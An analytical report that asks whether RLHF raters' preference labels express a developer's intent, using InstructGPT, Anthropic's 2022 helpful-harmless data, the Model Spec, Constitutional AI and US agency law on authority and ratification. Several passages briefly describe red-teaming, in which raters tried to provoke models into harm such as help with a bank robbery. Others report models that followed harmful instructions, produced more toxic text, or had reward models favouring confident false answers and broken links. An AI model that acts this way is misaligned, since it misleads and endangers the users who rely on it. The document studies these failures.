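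Suppose a training rater preferred a very helpful output with a false claim in it to a duller, accurate one. The rater followed the instruction, but it is doubtful that the label reflects what OpenAI intended. Similarly, a newspaper editor with room for only 500 words per article might have a copy editor cut every article to that length, and print the shortened versions, while thinking the originals were better. A new employee who studied the cuts to learn the editor's taste would wrongly conclude that the editor likes short articles. The training label records the choice the researchers asked for at that stage, and they may have thought the accurate output was better.

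A defender can fairly reply that the researchers did intend *this* model to put helpfulness first. They write that they allow it to produce harmful or dishonest outputs when a user requests them, and a developer can sincerely intend something it hopes to improve on later. But the researchers also say that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it follows harmful instructions. When a user explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. The researchers accepted this because they wanted a helpful model, so a label that favors a harmful output reflects that compromise, not approval of the output.

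The different priorities matter only where the aims conflict, which may not be often. On tasks such as summarization, where the output should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. So training that put helpfulness first still made the model more truthful. Where the aims did conflict, though, someone inferring the researchers' values from the rankings alone would wrongly conclude that they cared more about helpfulness than about truth, and would have to read the paper to learn otherwise.

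### How OpenAI screened its raters

The researchers chose their training raters from a larger pool of candidates, using four criteria:

1. **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked prompts and outputs that could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political. The researchers had marked the same material and measured how often the candidates agreed with them.
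2. **Ranking outputs.** Candidates ranked outputs by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. **Writing answers.** Candidates answered sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
4. **Self-assessment.** Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The researchers wanted a team that could cover many groups between them, but for legal reasons could not hire people by demographic characteristics.

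The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement on flagging and on rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Because the self-assessment was subjective, they made the final selection subjectively.

A 75 percent agreement rate is demanding if the researchers disagreed with each other as often as those in the 2020 summarization project, who agreed 73 percent of the time. Many of those researchers might have failed the test. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differ and Ouyang and colleagues do not report how often they agreed with each other. Some candidates will also pass by luck. If the ranking test had 50 independent comparisons (the paper doesn't give the number), a candidate who would agree with the researchers 70 percent of the time in the long run would reach the cutoff about one time in five. That rater's work would then match the researchers'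 judgment less often than the test suggested.

Coyne sees minor "self-defeat" in this screening, meaning that parts of it work against its purpose. On Coyne's reading, the sensitive-speech test and the self-assessment look for raters with moral knowledge of their own, as the evidence model would. The criticism doesn't fit the sensitive-speech test very well, because the researchers scored candidates on agreement with the researchers' own labels. It fits the self-assessment better, but even there the researchers may just have wanted their model not to insult groups they knew little about. A rater who recognizes such insults helps carry out that wish, which is consistent with the extension model. But a researcher who doesn't recognize an insult can't check whether the rater was right to penalize it.

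### What the agreement figures measure

To check whether the model had learned only the tastes of the people who trained it, the researchers hired a second group of raters from the same vendors, without screening them or training on their labels. These held-out raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the training raters did. They agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5 percent for the screened training raters.

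The unscreened raters agreed with each other more often. If the reported margins are 95 percent confidence intervals, like the paper's error bars, the 4.7-point gap has a margin of about 2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The gap doesn't show that the screening failed, because it has other possible explanations. The unscreened raters may have ranked outputs that were easier to tell apart. Screening could also have lowered agreement, because the researchers wanted people who would notice offense to different groups, and people who notice different things will rank outputs differently. Or the unscreened raters may have relied on a simple cue, such as length, and applied it in similar ways.

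These agreement rates are weak evidence of whether the raters chose what the researchers wanted, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that raters in both groups make independent mistakes, and that the screened raters pick the answer the researchers would prefer 84 percent of the time. They will then agree with each other about 73 percent of the time. Suppose also that the unscreened raters try to pick the longer output and succeed 87 percent of the time, so that they agree about 77 percent of the time. If the researchers prefer the longer output in only 60 percent of comparisons, the unscreened raters will match the researchers only 57 percent of the time. Both agreement rates would equal the published ones, but the group that agreed more often would be much worse at choosing what the developer wanted. The entry test makes it less likely that the screened raters were the ones following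 a crude rule, but the agreement rates do not rule it out.

In another experiment, the researchers divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four groups, and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models predicted the choices of the left-out raters 69.6 ± 0.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4 percent for the raters whose labels they were trained on. The small drop suggests that the groups had similar preferences. But all five groups apparently came from the screened team, so the experiment can't show the effect of the screening. If every group shared a habit that the researchers disliked, a reward model trained on four groups would predict it in the fifth.

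Even if every label counted as OpenAI's judgment, the training used a reward model that predicted that judgment imperfectly. The reward model correctly predicted individual raters' choices 69.6 percent of the time. If the screened raters match the researchers 84 percent of the time, as in the example above, the reward model would match the researchers about 79 percent of the time, slightly less often than a single rater would.

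The researchers could have tested whether screening brought the labels closer to the developer's intent by ranking a fresh set of outputs themselves and comparing their rankings with those of both groups of raters. This would have been straightforward, since they used the same labeling software as the raters. The 2020 project had published such a comparison, but the InstructGPT paper mentions agreement with researchers only as a condition for hiring. The screening gives some reason to expect that the labels reflected the researchers' judgment, but the paper doesn't show how often they did.

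### From rater instructions to the Model Spec

OpenAI has since written down much more of what it wants. When it published the first Model Spec in 2024, it said it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers" working on RLHF. The RTInsights trade-press article *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning* calls these trainers data labelers. OpenAI also planned to explore whether models could learn directly from the Spec, without raters.

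Later versions address the model itself. In the April 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI wrote that it was training its models to align to the document's principles. The October 2025 edition has an overview intended mainly for human readers and describes the rest as "direct instructions to the model". In March 2026, however, OpenAI explained that the Spec's primary audience is human, and listed employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers, but not raters. OpenAI does say that the examples and decision rubrics are meant to help both models and humans, which would include any raters who use the Spec, apply it consistently in gray areas.

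A rater who works from the Spec has a better claim to speak for OpenAI than an InstructGPT rater had. Anyone at the company can propose changes to the Spec, dozens of people have contributed text, and stakeholders from several departments approve the final version. This process provides much of the support that was missing in 2022 for inferring OpenAI's intent from the research team's. The Spec also settles cases that the InstructGPT guidelines left open. For instance, a rater who has read its tobacco example no longer has to decide whether a business plan is "slightly" less harmless than a lecture. OpenAI continues to add such guidance. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. InstructGPT had handled these poorly, and when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered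 several theories instead of questioning the premise.

But when the Spec settles a case, the Spec itself states OpenAI's intent, and a correct label only repeats it. The delegation argument is needed for the other cases, where raters still have discretion. OpenAI doesn't claim its decision rubrics are a mechanical rule, and it compares the Spec to a constitution, which can't cover every case in advance and needs later rulings. If a rater's label serves as such a ruling, the rater has decided what the Spec means for that case, and OpenAI may not yet have a view. OpenAI also says the Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions. Raters may therefore have fuller instructions than the public, so an outsider who finds that a label conflicts with the Spec can't be sure the rater made a mistake.

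Customers also have a more explicit role now. In 2022 they influenced InstructGPT through the prompts they happened to send. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, most of the Spec is now guidelines that users and the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override. A sarcastic answer might be wrong by default but right for a customer who asked for sarcasm. A rater who doesn't know what the customer asked for can't reliably apply even a well-written policy.

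The Spec also lets outsiders distinguish what OpenAI wants from what its models do. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, a commentary on the 2024 draft, argues that this protects the company, because regulators and courts often care about intent. OpenAI would lose that protection if it treated everything a model learned from its raters' labels as the company's intent.

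Recent research suggests that a developer's documents can change what a model learns from its training examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in work by Anthropic and its fellows program, trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model spec before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed. The standard approach they describe uses demonstrations of good behavior, not raters' comparisons, so the result may not apply to comparisons. If it does, one model could learn what the developer meant while another learned something else from the same labels, even if every rater had followed the instructions.

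## Anthropic's 2022 dialogue data: raters told to use their own judgment

OpenAI's InstructGPT team wrote detailed rules and screened its raters. At Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave theirs almost no definitions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* was meant to test training techniques, not to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, so raters could mostly interpret the words "as they see fit". The extension model fits this badly, because the raters were not trying to answer as Anthropic would. But a defender of the delegation argument can claim instead that Anthropic intended to accept whatever the raters chose.

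### How Anthropic collected the labels

A rater opened a chat with a model, typed a message and saw two possible replies. The conversation continued from the reply the rater picked, and the next message brought another pair. A typical conversation produced about four labels. Since raters wrote the messages themselves, they didn't have to guess what a user wanted, which InstructGPT's raters often had to do.

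In the helpfulness task, raters asked for help with anything a chatbot can do in text, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke the model into doing harm, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply. The researchers chose this design so that raters could trick the models as thoroughly as possible. For training, the researchers treated the less harmful reply as the better one. The finished datasets contained about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

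Under these rules, the same choice can produce opposite labels. Suppose a rater doing the helpfulness task asks for the tobacco business plan and picks the plan over the ethical questions. Training will favor the plan. If a rater doing the red-teaming task makes the same request and picks the plan as the more harmful reply, training will favor the questions. Both raters followed their instructions, and they may have the same opinion of tobacco.

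The researchers recruited raters on Upwork and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They looked closely only at the most prolific raters, about 20 people who accounted for about 80 percent of the data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting discussions would also judge replies well. They banned a few people for very poor work, but did not filter raters by how often they agreed with the researchers. They also discarded comparisons in which raters expressed only the weakest available preference, whichever reply they preferred.

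The researchers chose this design partly because spot-checking someone's writing was easier than checking their labels. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as good value for money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They also expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to put into rules. A detailed rulebook might have replaced some of those intuitions with the researchers' attempt to describe them.

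### Agreement with Anthropic's researchers

The researchers later compared their own choices with the raters' and found that the two matched only about 63 percent of the time, which they call poor compared with OpenAI's projects. Guessing would produce 50 percent agreement, so the chance-corrected agreement is 0.26, less than half of the 0.54 in the 2020 summarization project. The 63 percent figure comes from about 320 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The researchers also suspect that these comparisons were unrepresentative, because their reward model predicted the raters' choices several points less accurately on them than on the full test set.

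For a developer who wants raters to extend its own judgment, 63 percent would be a bad result. But a developer who wants independent opinions gains little from raters who repeat its own, and courts value independence in jurors for a similar reason. Coyne therefore classes this project under the evidence model, citing the researchers' hope for a wise crowd and their choice of raters by the quality of their conversations. Coyne sees a minor inconsistency, saying that the researchers discussed hard cases with raters in a Slack channel and so diluted the raters' independent judgment. However, Bai and colleagues say in their description of recruitment that they set up the channel to ensure fair pay and hear about problems. If they used it only for that, it did not compromise the raters' independence.

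Combining people's judgments improves accuracy only if those people tend to be right. If 101 people judge the same pair independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each has a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time. Each of Anthropic's pairs came from one rater's conversation, so the raters did not vote on pairs, but a reward model has a similar effect when it learns what many labels have in common. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, which suggests that it averaged out some individual errors.

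Averaging across raters could not remove an error that most of them shared. The researchers had told raters that "lying isn't helpful" and to reward only honest replies, but did not expect much fact-checking. Raters often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, and more labels of this kind would only have trained the reward model more strongly to favor such links.

### The claim that Anthropic meant to defer

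A defender can accept all of this and still claim that the labels fitted Anthropic's intent. Anthropic asked raters to use their own understanding of "helpful" and "harmless", and every rater who answered sincerely did so. On this view, the researchers' disagreement with 37 percent of the labels they checked is irrelevant, because the researchers never asked raters to match their judgments.

Coyne's point that designers may want to follow the community's sense of harm offers some support. Such a preference has nested content, meaning it refers to someone else's judgment or, in other cases, to an independent standard such as what really is harmful. Raters can then be right for the job even if they would be bad at predicting the designers' own opinions. Similarly, a restaurant owner who hates spicy food can want a curry that the regulars will enjoy, and should ask them to taste it.

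But a rater can misjudge the designers' standard. If Anthropic wanted to know what the public considers harmful, Coyne would recommend raters who represent the public or know its views well. About 20 prolific crowdworkers, chosen for the quality of their conversation, are unlikely to be representative. If Anthropic wanted replies that were actually harmless, choosing thoughtful writers makes more sense, but some of their labels will still be wrong about harm. In both cases, some labels will not fit what Anthropic wanted unless its deference was unconditional, meaning that it intended to accept the raters' choices even when they misjudged the public or the facts.

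Anthropic's tests suggest that its deference to raters had limits, because the tests required Anthropic to have its own view of good behavior. In earlier work, its researchers had written pairs of replies and decided which was better. They used these pairs to check whether the reward model had learned to prefer helpful and harmless behavior "according to some independent standard". The model chose the reply the researchers had judged better 86 percent of the time, and they concluded that the raters' data had taught it "the desired lessons".

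In one of these pairs, a user asks how American presidential elections work. One reply admits to not knowing and suggests a Google search. The other confidently gives an explanation with errors, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win). Anthropic considered the admission of ignorance better, but the reward model strongly preferred the confident explanation. The researchers call this a failure of honesty. They note that, because they wrote the bad answer themselves, the pair may have been unlike anything in the training data, so raters might not have made the same choice. Still, Anthropic called the reward model's choice incorrect without first asking what the raters thought.

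A defender might answer that Anthropic deferred to the raters while it collected the labels and judged the results afterwards. This answer is coherent and fits the researchers' stated goal of testing their methods. But deciding to collect people's opinions for an experiment is much weaker than intending a chatbot to act on them. For example, a psychologist who asks volunteers to rate photographs intends to record whatever they answer, without adopting their taste.

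Other developers have even less basis for calling the labels their own intent. Anthropic published its data, and Buyl and colleagues counted more than 240 models whose developers had used it in training. Those developers did not select or instruct the raters. At most, they can approve the labels after the fact by using them, and they cannot claim Anthropic's 2022 intention to defer to the raters as their own.

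### What a model can learn from a developer who defers

If Anthropic did defer unconditionally to its raters, whichever answer the rater chose in the tobacco case satisfies its intention. That intention therefore gives a model no reason to read the label as Anthropic's own view of the case.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes this precise. Suppose the model has to work out whether Anthropic prefers the plan or the questions, and observes that the rater picked the plan. Then

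new odds = old odds × P(rater picks plan, if Anthropic prefers plan) / P(rater picks plan, if Anthropic prefers questions).

If the rater would have made the same choice whatever Anthropic thought, the two probabilities are equal and the label doesn't change the odds. If raters match the developer's view 77 percent of the time on both kinds of case, the label multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3. At 63 percent agreement, it multiplies them by about 1.7.

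Anthropic's labels therefore contained some information about its researchers' views, because raters and researchers partly agreed on what makes a good reply. A stranger who shared the raters' ideas and labeled the same pairs for another company would have supplied just as much, so the information doesn't depend on Anthropic having delegated anything.

Unconditional deference also makes it harder to correct a model. If the model learned from its raters to produce broken links, Anthropic would need to appeal to something other than the raters' choices, such as its instruction about honesty, to call this a mistake.

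Deferring to raters also could not settle how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, because each rater judged one quality at a time. Reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other, so the two sets of labels often conflicted. The researchers solved this by training on a mixture of both. Larger reward models were less sensitive to the exact proportions, but someone still had to choose a mixture, and no rater had said how much harm was worth accepting for how much help. The researchers also came to regret having raters steer the red-teaming conversations toward worse replies, which is useful for finding bad behavior but probably not for teaching good behavior.

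### Measuring how raters used their discretion

Buyl and colleagues developed a way to estimate how much of a dataset depends on raters' discretion. They start with a list of principles and ask, for each pair of replies, which reply each principle favors. A principle scores +1 if it favors the first reply, −1 if it favors the second and 0 if it favors neither. The pair then falls into one of three categories:

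- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors a reply, and none favors the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favor the first reply and others favor the second.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either reply.

In cases of consensus, the rater has no discretion, so Buyl and colleagues call a label "arbitrary" if it contradicts the principles. In the other categories, the rater has to decide, and no label counts as arbitrary.

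In one conversation in Anthropic's data, a user insists that companies should not hire mentally ill people because they are unreliable. One reply asks whether a person should be "reliable" in a job. The other says it is a really bad idea to hire people with untreated mental health problems for certain jobs. The principles about avoiding harm and not giving professional advice each scored +1, favoring the question. A principle that Buyl and colleagues shorten to "be confident in responses" scored −1, favoring the other reply. The remaining 18 principles scored 0. The pair was therefore a conflict, and the rater was free to choose either reply. The dataset records the question as the better reply.

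The third score is debatable, however. Under the full principle, an AI should never provide information unless it is very confident that the information is valid. The question provides no information, while the other reply makes several doubtful claims about mental illness, so the principle arguably favors the question. If it does, the scores become +1, +1 and +1, and the pair becomes a consensus. The rater would then have no discretion, and a label favoring the other reply would count as arbitrary.

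Buyl and colleagues applied the method to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from the PKU-Alignment group. The last row of the table is the consensus rate multiplied by the rate of arbitrary labels.

| | Anthropic harmlessness data | PKU-SafeRLHF, general preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 50.7% | 39.1% |
| Conflict | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Indifference | 33.0% | 47.4% |
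| Arbitrary labels, as a share of consensus pairs | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Arbitrary labels, as a share of all pairs | about 15% | about 6% |

Raters who flipped a coin would produce arbitrary labels on half of the consensus pairs, so a rate of 28.9 percent is substantial. But the rate applies only to consensus pairs, not to all the labels, and it doesn't mean that any rater disobeyed Anthropic. The raters never saw the 21 principles, which were starting statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a later project that let a group of outsiders help choose a model's principles. OpenAI's model GPT-4o decided which reply each principle favored, and Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying even a single principle, such as "reject cruelty," can require discretion.

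The list also fit the raters' task poorly, because it includes being helpful and being obedient to the user, while these raters had to pick the more harmful reply. If only "be helpful" favored a reply, the pair counted as a consensus, and a rater who found that reply more harmful was counted as giving an arbitrary label despite doing the task correctly. The list also contains opposing principles, since one puts the common good above individual rights and preferences and another puts individual liberty above collective welfare. Hardly any developer could intend both without a rule for choosing between them.

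The figures therefore measure how far the labels were from one possible specification, which still helps test the delegation argument. If Anthropic had adopted these 21 principles and GPT-4o's way of applying them as a complete statement of its intent, about 15 percent of the harmlessness labels would have contradicted that intent. About 49 percent would have come from cases the principles left to the rater, and only about 36 percent would have been labels the principles required. A better list would change these numbers, but adding principles tends to turn cases of indifference into cases of conflict as well as consensus.

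Reward models trained on the labels followed the principles somewhat more closely than the raters did. Buyl and colleagues trained two such models on Anthropic's data. The models contradicted a consensus 21.8 and 22.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.9 percent for the raters. This fits the hope that individual raters' errors would partly cancel out. The models also ranked the principles much as the raters' choices did, with about 14 and 21 percent of pairs in the opposite order.

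The language models that Buyl and colleagues then trained with these reward models matched the raters' priorities much less closely than the reward models did. They put about 71 and 44 percent of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the raters, roughly the same as before the training. The researchers tested the models by asking them which of two replies was better, and the answers may not show how the models write their own replies. But if the result holds more widely, a developer could defer to its raters completely and still end up with a model that doesn't reflect their priorities.

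### From raters to a written constitution

Within months, Anthropic had a way to give part of the raters' work to a model. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes assistants first trained only on raters' helpfulness labels. To make them harmless as well, Anthropic used feedback from an AI model that applied a list of written principles, the "constitution". With this method, raters still judged helpfulness but no longer judged harm.

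Anthropic can more plausibly claim labels as its own when they follow its written principles than when they follow each rater's idea of harm. According to Coyne, typical instructions to raters, such as avoiding harmfulness, are so thin that they hardly encode the designers' preferences, while the principles in a constitution are specific enough to encode some of them. Choosing the principles therefore belongs to the extension model. But when a language model applies them, it draws on what it learned about words and moral intuitions from a vast amount of human writing. Coyne compares this step to the evidence or authority model, because the judgments don't come from the designers.

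The result also depends on how the training uses the principles. According to a description by Anthropic that Buyl and colleagues quote, the model draws one principle each time it revises a reply or compares two, instead of considering the whole list. In the tobacco case, a principle about helping the user would probably favor the plan, and one about avoiding harm might favor the ethical questions. Both influence the training over many draws, so how much each counts depends partly on how many principles of each kind are on the list. The people who wrote the list may never have intended that balance.

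*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to argue that writing more principles would not remove the need for judgment. Even a perfectly clear principle can leave open which facts matter and how broadly to read it. For example, "Avoid harm" doesn't specify whether helping to plan a tobacco company counts as causing harm. If a developer leaves this question to an AI model, the model interprets the principle.

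This argument is persuasive when principles conflict or are vague, but less worrying in easy cases. In an example from Buyl and colleagues, a user who needs an emergency number gets either "911" or "I don't know". Applying "be helpful" here still takes some interpretation, but almost everyone would apply it the same way, so the choice reflects what whoever wrote the principle wanted. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* also goes too far in suggesting that arbitrary labels are best understood as misreading or ignoring the principles, because Anthropic's raters could not have misread a list that nobody had shown them.

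An AI grader may apply a text more consistently than a crowd would and still not follow the developer's intent. When Buyl and colleagues asked GPT-4o simply which reply was better, it contradicted a consensus on Anthropic's data less than 1 percent of the time, which is unsurprising because GPT-4o had also decided which reply each principle favored. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted a consensus about 9 percent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 about 16 percent. Neither model was given the principles when making these choices, and both might have come closer to GPT-4o if they had been. Even so, a developer that replaces one grader with another may change some of its labels without changing its constitution.

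Outsiders can rarely tell how developers now divide this work between people and models. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed three years of public documentation for six families of models, including Claude and GPT. Developers increasingly relied on model-generated data and rarely specified which objective should take priority when two conflicted. Their more recent documents did not disclose how they collected human feedback. If one of these newer models lectured a user about tobacco, an outsider usually couldn't tell whether it had learned this from raters' labels, a written principle, or another model's interpretation of that principle.

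## Agency law: when one person's act counts as another's

Agency law is the nearest legal counterpart to premise 5, the general principle behind the delegation argument. It lets a company sign contracts through a sales manager and a client settle a lawsuit through a lawyer. According to the Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a teaching text, people agree to answer for someone else's acts because they can get more done than they could alone and can leave decisions to experts.

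American courts often rely on the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made rules written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under its rules, many of the raters' labels could legally count as the developer's, including some the developer would have rejected.

### Whether raters are agents

Under § 1.01, agency arises when one person (the principal) shows assent to having another (the agent) act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent owes the principal loyalty.

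Assent is easy to find, since the developer or its contractor offers the work and the rater accepts it. Control varies more. In an example from the casebook, someone who repairs bicycles for a shop and follows the owner's detailed handbook is the owner's agent. Someone who sets their own hours, ignores the handbook and does the repairs in the alley is not. InstructGPT's raters, with their written rules and chat room, resemble the first mechanic. Anthropic's raters, who picked their own topics and interpreted "helpful" for themselves, had more freedom. But the Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction from a federal appeals court, requires only a *right* to control how the agent works, so a developer that leaves its raters alone may still be their principal. (Whether raters are employees or independent contractors is a separate matter.)

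It is less clear that raters act on the developer's behalf towards anyone else. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes an agent as someone with power to affect the principal's legal relations. For example, when a sales manager signs an order, the company takes on a duty to the customer. A rater who picks the ethical questions over the tobacco business plan creates no new duty for the developer, and nobody outside the project relies on the choice.

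Some definitions are broader. The Ninth Circuit instruction covers anyone who performs services under another's control, and does not mention third parties. Kleinberger (2011) writes in the textbook chapter *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* that agency likely applies whenever a person or organization seeks to act through the efforts of others. Under either definition, raters could well be agents.

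Even so, only some of the consequences of agency suit raters' work. Oxford Law Blogs separates inward-looking consequences, the duties that principal and agent owe each other, from outward-looking ones, which concern third parties. The inward-looking consequences fit rating well. For example, an agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions (§ 8.09) and must not exploit the principal's confidential information (§ 8.05). But premise 5 relies on the idea that an agent's act counts as the principal's, which belongs mainly to the outward-looking consequences, and these fit rating much less well.

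### Raters who work through a vendor

If a labeling vendor such as Scale AI is the developer's agent, the raters it recruits may be subagents. Under § 3.15, a subagent is someone an agent appoints to do what the agent has agreed to do for the principal. Each rater would then be an agent of both the vendor and the developer, and the vendor would be responsible to the developer for the rater's conduct. The vendor needs authority to appoint subagents, but a contract for tens of thousands of labels presumably implies it.

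If the vendor is not the developer's agent, this chain does not connect the raters to the developer. A company that collects labels on its own account and sells them to whoever wants them is a supplier. Similarly, neither Anthropic nor its raters were working for the developers who trained models on Anthropic's published data. OpenAI's 2019 arrangement is harder to classify, since OpenAI wrote the instructions but left recruitment and most quality control to Scale.

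An agent's knowledge can also count as the principal's. Under § 5.03, when a court decides a principal's legal relations with a third party, it treats the principal as having notice of facts that the agent knows or has reason to know, if those facts matter to the agent's duties. This keeps companies from avoiding notice by having other people do their reading. There are exceptions for agents who are working against the principal or who owe someone else a duty of secrecy. Suppose a rater notices that a reply recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, but picks it because the other reply is worse. If a user later takes that dose, the user's lawyers could argue that the developer had notice of the danger, even though nobody on its staff had read the reply.

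This rule concerns facts, such as the error in the dose. The rater's opinion that one reply is better is not a fact about the replies in the same sense, so at most the developer would have notice that the rater held that opinion. When a court imputes knowledge to a company, it decides who bears a loss without finding that anyone in charge knew the fact.

### What a rater has authority to choose

Under § 2.01, an agent has actual authority to take an action when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wishes the agent to take it. Section 2.02 defines when that belief is reasonable. An instruction has the meaning the agent knows the principal intended or, if the agent does not know, the meaning a reasonable person in the agent's position would give it.

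This is close to Coyne's extension model, and it also handles mistakes in instructions sensibly. If an InstructGPT rater noticed the stray score in the instructions for judging toxic text and knew what the researchers meant, the rater had authority to follow that meaning instead of the misprint.

The agent's belief has to come from what *this* principal communicated. In the casebook's example, an assistant at a bicycle shop reads in a trade magazine that shop owners typically want their assistants to fetch coffee, so the assistant buys a coffee and has the seller bill the owner. The assistant probably has no authority to do this. A rater who marks down the tobacco plan only because AI companies have a reputation for caution reasons the same way. The rater's guess may be right, but it isn't based on anything the developer told the rater.

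If the principal sets a task without specific directions, the agent may use discretion over the details. The Supreme Court of Nebraska stated this rule in *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* (2009), which the casebook reprints. Frank Koricic signed the papers when his elderly mother, Manda Baker, entered a nursing home. One was an optional agreement to settle disputes by arbitration instead of in court. The court held that he had authority to sign the papers she needed for admission, but not the arbitration agreement, because the home would have admitted her without it. So an agent's discretion covers what the task involves, but not optional additions. A rater can't compare two replies without choosing between them, so choosing in a doubtful case is part of the task.

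Because authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief, an agent can have authority to do something the principal does not want. If a developer words its guidelines badly and a rater reasonably misreads them, the resulting label is authorized. Most of the labels that Anthropic's researchers disagreed with were probably authorized too, because Anthropic had left the interpretation of the task to its raters. It is reasonable to hold a developer responsible for unclear or open-ended instructions, but this means that an authorized label is not necessarily one the developer agreed with.

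### Accepting a label after the fact

If an agent acts without authority, the principal can later ratify the act, which gives it the same effect as if the agent had been authorized from the start. This backdating is a legal fiction, so liking a label after seeing it doesn't mean the developer intended it beforehand.

A principal can ratify an unauthorized act by stating its assent or by behaving in a way that justifies assuming it assents. In *Ratification*, DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains that silence alone is not assent, even if the principal knows all the material facts. Keeping the benefit of the act is better evidence of assent. Training on a label looks like keeping its benefit, and the delegation argument treats it that way.

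But keeping a benefit can be ambiguous, because ratification requires consent to something specific. DeMott describes *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), in which a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that the state bar runs for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. A Colorado appeals court held that this did not clearly follow, since nothing the client had signed indicated that accepting the money would ratify the settlement.

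According to DeMott, a principal can authorize in advance everything an agent does on its behalf without considering each deal, but ratification, which is consent after the fact, is ineffective if it is open-ended. This poses a difficulty for the delegation argument, which needs ratification to cover particular labels. A developer that trains on a delivery of 60,000 labels has plainly agreed to use the delivery, but it is much less clear that it has consented to the tobacco label in it.

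The principal also has to know the material facts (§ 4.06). For the tobacco label, these would include at least the two replies and the rater's choice, and perhaps the guidelines the rater was using. This requirement doesn't protect a principal who knowingly takes the risk of ignorance. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a principal knows that its agent has bought a chandelier removed from an old building, and approves the purchase without inspecting it. The principal can't back out on discovering that the chandelier needs expensive rewiring.

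This exception gives the defender the best argument about labels that nobody at the developer reads, but it supports only the responsibility reading. The buyer has to pay for the rewiring, but never wanted faulty wiring. Similarly, a developer that knowingly trains on labels without looking may be responsible for the tobacco label, but its decision not to look is not evidence of which reply it prefers. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, another model instruction, juries must find a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". If a developer met this standard for a label, the case that it endorsed the label would be much stronger.

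Under § 4.07, a principal that ratifies a transaction must accept all of it. If an agent wins a contract by lying to a customer, the principal can't keep the contract and disown the lies. DeMott explains that if only consent mattered, principals could accept just the parts they liked. The rule protects the customer, who would otherwise end up with a different deal from the one agreed. Labeling usually involves no such customer, so it is hard to see why a developer shouldn't keep 900 labels from a batch of 1,000 and discard the rest. If a court did treat the batch as one transaction, the developer would have to accept 100 labels it wanted to reject, and ratification would be even weaker evidence of its views.

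### A case in which ratification failed

On December 6, 2011, Flemming Kristensen received an unwanted text message offering a loan of up to $5,000. The sender, a marketing business called AC Referral, had bought lists of phone numbers and loaded them into a program that sent advertisements. The message violated the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, an American law against unsolicited automated calls and texts. Kristensen sued five other companies connected to the campaign.

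Three of them were payday lenders. They bought the details of potential customers, known as leads, from a company called LeadPile. LeadPile got leads from Click Media, which got them from thousands of "publishers", including AC Referral. When a lead resulted in a loan, the lender paid Click Media, which gave the publisher a share. Click Media's contract with AC Referral allowed advertising by text message and required AC Referral to obey the Act.

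Kristensen argued that all five companies had ratified the messages by accepting the benefits while unreasonably failing to investigate AC Referral's methods. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*, Judge Ikuta (2018) wrote that the lenders and LeadPile could not have ratified anything, because AC Referral was not their agent and had not claimed to be. It had no contract with them and had not heard of them before the lawsuit.

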